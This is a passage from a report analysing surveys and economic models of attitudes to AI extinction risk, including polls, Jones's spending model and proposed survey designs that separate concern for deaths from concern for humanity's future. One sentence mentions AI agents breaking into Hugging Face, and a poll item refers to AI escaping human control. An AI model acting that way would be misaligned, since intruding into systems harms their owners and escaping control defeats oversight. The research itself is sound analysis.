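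Respondents chose one proposal from each pair. They chose proposals aimed at safety 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44% of the time. This difference of 12 percentage points was about four times the difference that either of the other features made.

Those numbers somewhat understate the preference. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show which purpose people preferred. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072).

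Lundgren and Tallberg can estimate how much safety matters to people's choices because respondents had to give up one purpose to get the other. But respondents did not know how many deaths a proposal would prevent. Safety might mean protection from unfair dismissal in the workplace, or from wrongful arrest in policing. Someone who had never thought about extinction could show the same preference for safety.

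The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's own poll of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. One option, mandatory safety standards, would require companies to guard against extreme risks, such as AI that helps people make bioweapons or escapes human control. Another, a ban, would stop companies from building more powerful systems until research proved them safe.

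| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. Depending on which question a pollster asked, they could report that most Americans want a ban or that only a fifth do. Policy choices therefore show which of the available options people prefer, not how much risk they would tolerate if they could set the limit themselves.

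The institute also asked people whether they agreed with three statements about control. Of those asked, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The third statement, which 84% agreed with, combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so some of those who agreed may not have thought the risk was serious.

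None of the three statements included a cost, so the forced choices are better evidence, though voters making those choices still had to guess what each policy would cost.

These opinions may have changed since the poll, which ended a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Lundgren and Tallberg note that prominent events have changed people's views on regulating nuclear power, and they expect opinions about AI to change similarly as people see more of its effects.

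Other surveys ask whether people agree with the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. At the book event, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards. The statement mentions extinction but gives no death toll for the other dangers it names.

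### No survey changes the death toll

None of these surveys varies the number of deaths up to and including extinction. The table describes each survey's questions, based on published accounts.

| Survey | Is extinction in the questions? | Do death tolls vary? | Is there a near-extinction case? | Do the questions about catastrophe mention future generations? | Who paid for it or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
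| Noetel | Described only as "catastrophic risk" | None reported | None reported | None reported | University of Queensland researchers |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | No, only "AI harms" | No | No | No | Researchers at Gothenburg and Stockholm universities |
| AI Policy Institute | Only in the 2023 poll | No | No | No | The institute itself |
| Bryson Gillette | Yes | No | No | No | Published by the Future of Life Institute |
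| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly: collapse of civilization, with no toll | No | Transformative Futures Institute |
| Kestin and Soares | Yes, combined with disempowerment | No | No | No | The researchers, one of whom was the speaker |
| Roy Morgan | Yes | No | No | No | Roy Morgan, with the Campaign for AI Safety in 2023 |
| Brauner and colleagues | Yes, as "destroys humanity" | No | None reported | None reported | German Research Foundation |

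Several of these organizations want stricter rules for AI, which gives them a reason to choose questions that make the public look worried. But in a poll that the Campaign for AI Safety helped run, 80% of Australians said AI did not present a risk of extinction in the next twenty years.

Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the city of one million varied the death toll, but it was about extinction from any cause and had no near-extinction case. Schubert and colleagues included a near-extinction case, but their catastrophe also had no stated cause.

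## What survey answers about AI risk can reveal about extinction

Suppose a survey asked people for the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for a benefit from AI, such as cures for most diseases. An answer of 1% would show how someone weighs extinction against the cures, but not how much of extinction's badness they attribute to the deaths and how much to the end of humanity.

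In the formula D(s), the deaths of everyone now alive score 1 and extinction scores 1 + E. Let B be how good a person thinks the benefit is on the same scale, so a B of 0.01 would make up for a hundredth of the badness of those deaths. If p is the highest chance of extinction the person would accept, then

p × (1 + E) = B.

(This treats the benefit as certain. If extinction would cancel it, B has to be multiplied by 1 − p, which hardly matters when p is 1%.)

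Two people could both answer 1% while disagreeing about extinction. One thinks the cures are worth 0.01 and has an E of zero, so she adds nothing for the loss of humanity's future. The other thinks the cures are worth 0.1 and has an E of 9, so he considers that loss nine times as bad as 8 billion deaths. The survey could not distinguish between them, even with a larger sample, because any value of E fits an answer of 1% if B is unknown.

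A researcher who knew B could work out E. For example, half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and lengthening lives by 20 years. Suppose they took "catastrophe" to mean extinction. If a respondent thinks the average person has 40 years left and values every year equally, the extra 20 years alone give a B of 0.5, so refusing the 1% risk implies an E above 49. But if the respondent doubts that AI would deliver the extra years, or doesn't much want to live to 100, B might be below 0.01 and E could be zero.

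The calculation also assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. Suppose someone reacts to a 1% chance as if it were 5%. If their B is 0.05 and their E is zero, they would accept a chance of up to 1%. A researcher who knew their B but didn't know that they exaggerate small chances would conclude that their E was 4.

### People who fear only their own death

Some people might answer with only their own survival in mind. Extinction would kill them, so a purely self-interested person would see a 1% chance of extinction as just a 1% chance of dying.

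*The Paradox of Doom* compares the end of humanity with a person's own death, from that person's point of view. In its model, each year everyone has a chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. People care less about next year's income if they may not be alive to spend it. If m and M are both 1%, a selfish person gives next year about 98% of the weight of this year. If one of the risks rises to 2%, the weight falls to about 97%, regardless of which one rose.

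People who care about their descendants as much as themselves treat the two risks differently. If births in their family replace deaths, someone in the family will be there to enjoy next year's income as long as humanity survives. They therefore give next year 99% of the weight of this year. That figure stays the same if m, the risk of an individual's death, doubles, but falls to 98% if M, the risk of extinction, doubles.

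The model is about patience, not how bad extinction is, but it suggests a useful check, asking people what chance of their own death they would accept for the same benefit. A selfish person should give the same answer as for extinction. Someone who accepts a lower chance of extinction must care about other people or humanity's future, though they may only be thinking of their own children.

The model also implies that people who come to believe extinction is likely will become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it, unless they are convinced the investment would work. Expecting humanity to die out soon from some other cause can also lower a person's E without changing what they value. Researchers surveying people about AI therefore need to ask about such expectations or tell respondents to assume humanity would otherwise have a long future.

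### The price of avoiding a 1% risk

Economists have calculated how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction from AI if only present lives counted. The best-known calculation is in Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US output per person, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at about $86,000.

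The calculation, like standard cost-benefit analysis, has no term for extinction. Jones calls this the selfish perspective, and he sets the value of future generations at zero in his base case.

As a benchmark, he points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. The comparison also can't show whether people give extinction extra weight beyond the deaths it would cause, because nobody expected Covid-19 to end humanity.

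How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones starts with a rough calculation that multiplies three numbers:

- The effectiveness of spending is 0.01, which means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level.
- The risk is 1%.
- The value of a life is 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The result, 1.8%, is roughly the share of national income worth spending on the problem each year. In his full model, the best choice is to spend much more, 15.8% of income every year for ten years. The model assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending an entire year's income would remove half of the removable risk.

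Jones then adds future generations. He assumes that the future people who count are as numerous as the present population and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40. By his description, this triples what is at stake, which amounts to an E of 2. The best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of income. (Exact tripling in his equation gives 27.4%. The 29.5% fits an E of about 2.7, apparently because he subtracts the ten years before the risk arrives from present lives but not from future ones.)

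Spending rises much more slowly than E, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last and makes people give up something they value more. In the same equation, spending is about 40% of income when E is 9 and about 60% when E is 99. The size of the risk and 1 + E appear only multiplied together, so someone who puts the risk at 10% and has an E of zero would want to spend as much as someone who puts it at 1% and has an E of 9.

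A survey that asks how much society should spend therefore has the same problem as one that asks for an acceptable risk. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. Jones recommends spending more than that even without counting future generations, so the 11% figure is not strong evidence of concern for humanity's future.

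Jones's figures are very uncertain. When he varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations that ignored future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. When he included future generations, the average rose to 18.4%, and the best level was zero in 15% of simulations.

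### Why the value of a statistical life says little about extinction

The value of a statistical life is based on small risks of death. Martin and Pindyck (2019) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that it does not measure what someone would pay to avoid certain or likely death, an amount they expect to be much larger.

They also point out that the values need not add up sensibly across a population. At $10 million each, the lives of about 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. The country could not pay that amount to save itself, even though each person can easily afford a small reduction in risk.

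The choice of value matters even more when the risk is tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, discusses whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth. It reports that Posner valued each life at only $50,000 for a risk this small, because what people will pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to its probability. The article argues that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end, and uses $5 million instead. This raises the total value of 6 billion lives from $300 trillion to $30,000 trillion.

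Both positions make sense. Posner's figure reflects how people behave when they face tiny risks, while the objection is about how much their lives matter. Neither value includes anything for the loss of humanity's future. An analyst who treated the difference between the two totals as an extinction term would find an E of 99 that came entirely from the treatment of small probabilities.

### Paying for oneself and paying for the future

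In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley distinguish people's concern for their own safety from their concern for humanity's future. They argue that people's concern for their own safety is enough to justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to 9 billion, each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would prevent 181,500 expected deaths in the United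 States. At a low value of $7 million per statistical life, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.

The benefit might not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans who are already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, and that part alone is worth more than the package costs.

This calculation works without a separate term for extinction, and most of the catastrophes it covers could leave survivors. But some measures against catastrophe would do almost nothing for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. A self-interested person who didn't expect a place in the refuge would pay nothing for it.

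Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges if citizens have an "altruistic willingness to pay" for them, meaning they would pay out of moral concern. Economists often leave out this willingness to pay when the benefits go to other living people. Those people will also bear part of the cost, and anyone who values their safety should also regret their higher taxes. Future generations won't pay for refuges built now, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

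If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive ones. The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result. It would also imply a very small extinction term, E. If the refuges lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points over ten years, each person would be paying $50 for that reduction. At $7 million per life, the same person would pay $7,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points. Dividing $50 by $7,000 gives an E of about 0.007.

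Few people who think extinction is a terrible loss would recognize that number as their view. The gap may arise because people consider how bad an outcome is when they judge it, but consider their own budget and what everyone else contributes when they pay. In the published comment *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Survey designers have to specify this. Someone who thinks other countries should pay their share may offer very little, even if they care a lot about the future.

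### Questions that would separate the deaths from the extinction

A better survey would use several death tolls and keep the benefit the same. The design below is this report's own proposal, and no one appears to have tried it.

Researchers would ask for the highest acceptable chance of three catastrophes with the same cause, which kill 40% of humanity, 80% of humanity and everyone. They would tell people that humanity fully recovers from the first two. If the exponent a describes how badness grows with the toll, the three answers are

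- B / 0.4^a for the catastrophe that kills 40%,
- B / 0.8^a for the one that kills 80%, and
- B / (1 + E) for extinction.

Dividing one answer by another cancels B, so researchers don't need to know how much anyone values the benefit. If a person counts deaths equally and adds nothing for extinction, their answer for the 80% catastrophe is 1.25 times their answer for extinction. If they instead have an E of 9, it is 12.5 times as high.

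Comparing only these two catastrophes could still mislead, because a ratio of 1.56 could come from someone with an a of 1 and an E of 0.25 or from someone with an a of 2 and an E of zero. Researchers can distinguish these cases by using the 40% catastrophe. Humanity survives both the 40% and 80% catastrophes, so E can't affect the ratio between them, which is 2^a. Once researchers know a, they can calculate E by multiplying the ratio of extinction to the 80% catastrophe by 0.8^a and subtracting 1.

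The table shows the answers that different people would give if the benefit had a B of 0.1.

| Person | 40% die | 80% die | Everyone dies | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts deaths equally, E = 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Counts deaths equally, E = 9 | 25% | 12.5% | 1% | 12.5 |
| Numb to large numbers (a = 0.25), E = 0 | 12.6% | 10.6% | 10% | 1.06 |
| Extra weight on large tolls (a = 2), E = 0 | 62.5% | 15.6% | 10% | 1.56 |
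| Fears only their own death | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25 |

This design could detect an E of 0.3 and distinguish it from an E of 3, unlike the three-outcome test that Schubert and colleagues used.

The physics paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, a simpler question close to Parfit's. A yes or no answer wouldn't give the size of E. The paper also argues that policy should rest on the majority's view of future lives, which may differ from a writer's own.

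Doubts about recovery would distort the results of the proposed design, and may have distorted those of Schubert and colleagues' test. Suppose someone with an a of 1 and an E of 9 thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity would never recover from losing 80% of its people. They will accept a much lower chance of that catastrophe, because it might also deprive humanity of its future. The calculation would give an a of about 2.1 and an E of only 2.7. Researchers should therefore ask people afterwards whether they believed what they read about recovery.

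### Removing the respondent's own risk

The first and last rows of the table are identical. If everyone is equally at risk, a self-interested person has an 80% chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and is certain to die in an extinction. They therefore give a ratio of 1.25, the same as someone who cares equally about all 8 billion people. Adding the 40% catastrophe doesn't distinguish the two, because the self-interested person's chance of dying is proportional to the death toll.

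One solution is to tell respondents that they and everyone close to them would die in all three catastrophes. A self-interested person would then accept the same chance of each, while someone who cares about the number of deaths would still accept different chances.

Most people care about both themselves and others, so researchers would also need the check that *The Paradox of Doom* suggests, which is to ask respondents what chance of only them and those close to them dying they would accept for the same benefit. Suppose someone thinks those deaths would be as bad as the deaths of everyone else, but otherwise counts deaths equally and has an E of 9. With a B of 0.1, they would accept a 10% chance of the small group dying, a 5.6% chance of the 80% catastrophe and a 0.9% chance of extinction. The ratio of the last two chances is about 6, which understates their concern for humanity's future.

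To correct this, researchers can divide 1 by each answer, which gives 10, 18 and 110. These numbers are proportional to how bad the person thinks each outcome is. Subtracting the 10 for the person's own group leaves 8 and 100, and the ratio is again 12.5. For a self-interested person, the subtraction leaves zero in both cases.

Another solution is to ask about sterilization instead of death, as Schubert and colleagues did. If sterilizing someone is a tenth as bad as killing them, sterilizing 80% of people scores 0.08 and sterilizing everyone scores 0.1 + E. The ratio is 1.25 when E is zero and 7.5 when E is 0.5. With deaths, an E of 0.5 gives a ratio of only 1.9, so asking about sterilization makes a small extinction term much easier to detect. People who want children have a personal stake here too, so researchers would have to keep respondents' own fate the same in each scenario or look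 separately at people who don't plan to have any more children.

Refuges offer a third possibility. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. One programme would prevent it, and another would build a refuge from which a few thousand strangers would emerge to rebuild civilization. Prevention avoids both the deaths and the extinction, while the refuge avoids the extinction but almost none of the deaths. For someone who thinks the extinction itself is E times as bad as the deaths, the refuge is therefore worth E / (1 + E) as much as prevention. This fraction is zero if E is 0, a half if E is 1 and nine-tenths if E is 9.

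Both programmes deal with the same 1% chance, so it doesn't matter whether people exaggerate small probabilities. But the answers can't distinguish between people with large values of E, since an E of 99 already gives 0.99. Some people might also refuse to pay for a refuge because they think it unfair that it would save a few strangers but not them.

### Whether people would respond to the death toll

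These questions work only if people change their answers when the toll changes. In surveys about risk, they often don't.

Economists distinguish between weak and strong scope sensitivity. A study shows weak scope sensitivity if people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and strong scope sensitivity if they would pay roughly in proportion to the reduction. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites a review by Lindhjem and colleagues of 405 studies of the value of a statistical life, in which fewer than 20% met even the weak standard.

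Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the city of one million suggests how serious the problem could be. When the death toll rose about 8,000 times, the chance that people required before making prevention the highest priority only halved. If people's answers to the proposed questions were equally insensitive to the death toll, a ratio of 12.5 would shrink to 1.23 and a ratio of 1.25 to 1.02. Someone who would accept a 10% chance of extinction would then accept a 10.2% or 12.3% chance of the 80% catastrophe, depending on their E, and many people would round both figures to 10%.

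Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest asking about larger risks. Surveys often offer people a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is hard to imagine. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of around 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later. The difference was greatest among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

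Payments are harder to interpret when the reduction in risk is large. People can't keep paying at the same rate as the reduction grows, because they run out of money. They may also pay more for the same reduction when they already face a high risk, since money is of little use to someone who will probably die anyway. In Russian roulette, for example, it makes sense to pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one. A high payment to reduce the risk from AI might therefore come from someone who expects AI to kill them rather than someone with a high E.

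Herrera-Araujo and colleagues developed a correction for both effects and tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets of 5,000 people. Estimates of the value of a statistical life based on large risk reductions were 30% to 37% too low without the correction and accurate with it.

But the test could not show whether larger risks make real people more sensitive to scope, because the researchers programmed the invented people to respond sensibly to every change in risk and then added random noise to their answers. They hope to repeat the test with real respondents. For now, the case for using larger risks rests on evidence that people understand them better.

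Questions about extinction can use large risks fairly easily, since most of the answers in the table above fall between 10% and 60% if the benefit is big enough. Replacing the benefit with a direct comparison would also help. For example, a survey could ask whether a 2% chance of everyone dying is worse than a 10% chance of 80% of people dying. People who refuse to accept any risk of extinction could still answer this question. If they gave 0% for every catastrophe in the original version, researchers couldn't calculate a ratio.

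Showing people several tolls side by side would probably make them pay more attention to the numbers, as it did in the charity study of psychic numbing. It might also make them think their answers should differ. To check, researchers could randomly choose which toll each person sees first and compare the groups' first answers.

### When the acceptable chance is tiny

Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may have a threshold too low for any survey to measure. If a person who counts only deaths would accept a 1% chance of extinction, a person with the same B and an E of a million would accept about 1 in 100 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from official limits on radiation risks, counts future lives, and concludes that an acceptable risk of global catastrophe would be far below 1 in 10^22 a year. Nobody has an intuition for a number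 that small, and a slider marked in whole percentages would record it as zero.

At less extreme values, people's tendency to give small chances too much weight is less damaging than it seems. Suppose someone reacts to the square root of a probability, so that 1% feels like 10% and 0.01% feels like 1%. If they count deaths equally and have an E of zero, the ratio between the 80% catastrophe and extinction rises from 1.25 to 1.56, and the ratio between the 40% and 80% catastrophes rises from 2 to 4. Researchers would wrongly conclude that a is 2, but they would still get the correct E of zero when they used that figure to calculate it.

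But the same calculation gives 99 for a person with an E of 9. If people distort probabilities in this way, the design can show whether they add anything for extinction, but not how much they add. It could not even show whether they add anything if people treated every chance below some level as zero, or reacted to the possibility of extinction regardless of its probability.

### Payments that express attitudes

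Surveys could ask how much people would pay to prevent each catastrophe instead of what chance they would accept, but there is good evidence that people don't treat such questions as purchases. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* describes a study in which people said what they would pay to deal with 16 threats to health or the environment. The average amount they offered for each threat closely followed other measures of their attitudes, including a simple rating of how important the threat was. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had.

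In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that survey respondents and jurors awarding punitive damages both use dollar amounts to express how strongly they feel, as they might use a rating scale.

Someone who writes $100 for any terrible threat might write it for both extinction and the death of 80% of humanity. The ratio of the two amounts would be 1, even if they thought extinction was ten times as bad. People might also offer more to prevent extinction by AI than by an asteroid because they are angry at AI companies. If a survey compared extinction by AI with a natural disaster that left survivors, researchers could mistake this anger for extra concern about extinction itself.

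The amount people can pay is also limited. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. Nobody can give up more than 100%, so people have little room left to show that they care about the future as well as their own lives.

People's budgets don't limit the chance of extinction they say they would accept, but that answer could also express an attitude. Someone might write 1% to mean "almost never". Researchers could test for this by changing the benefit. If curing most diseases is worth ten times as much to someone as curing one common disease, they should accept ten times the risk for it, whatever their a and E. People who give the same percentage for both are probably not weighing the benefits against extinction, so researchers should not use their answers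 to estimate E.
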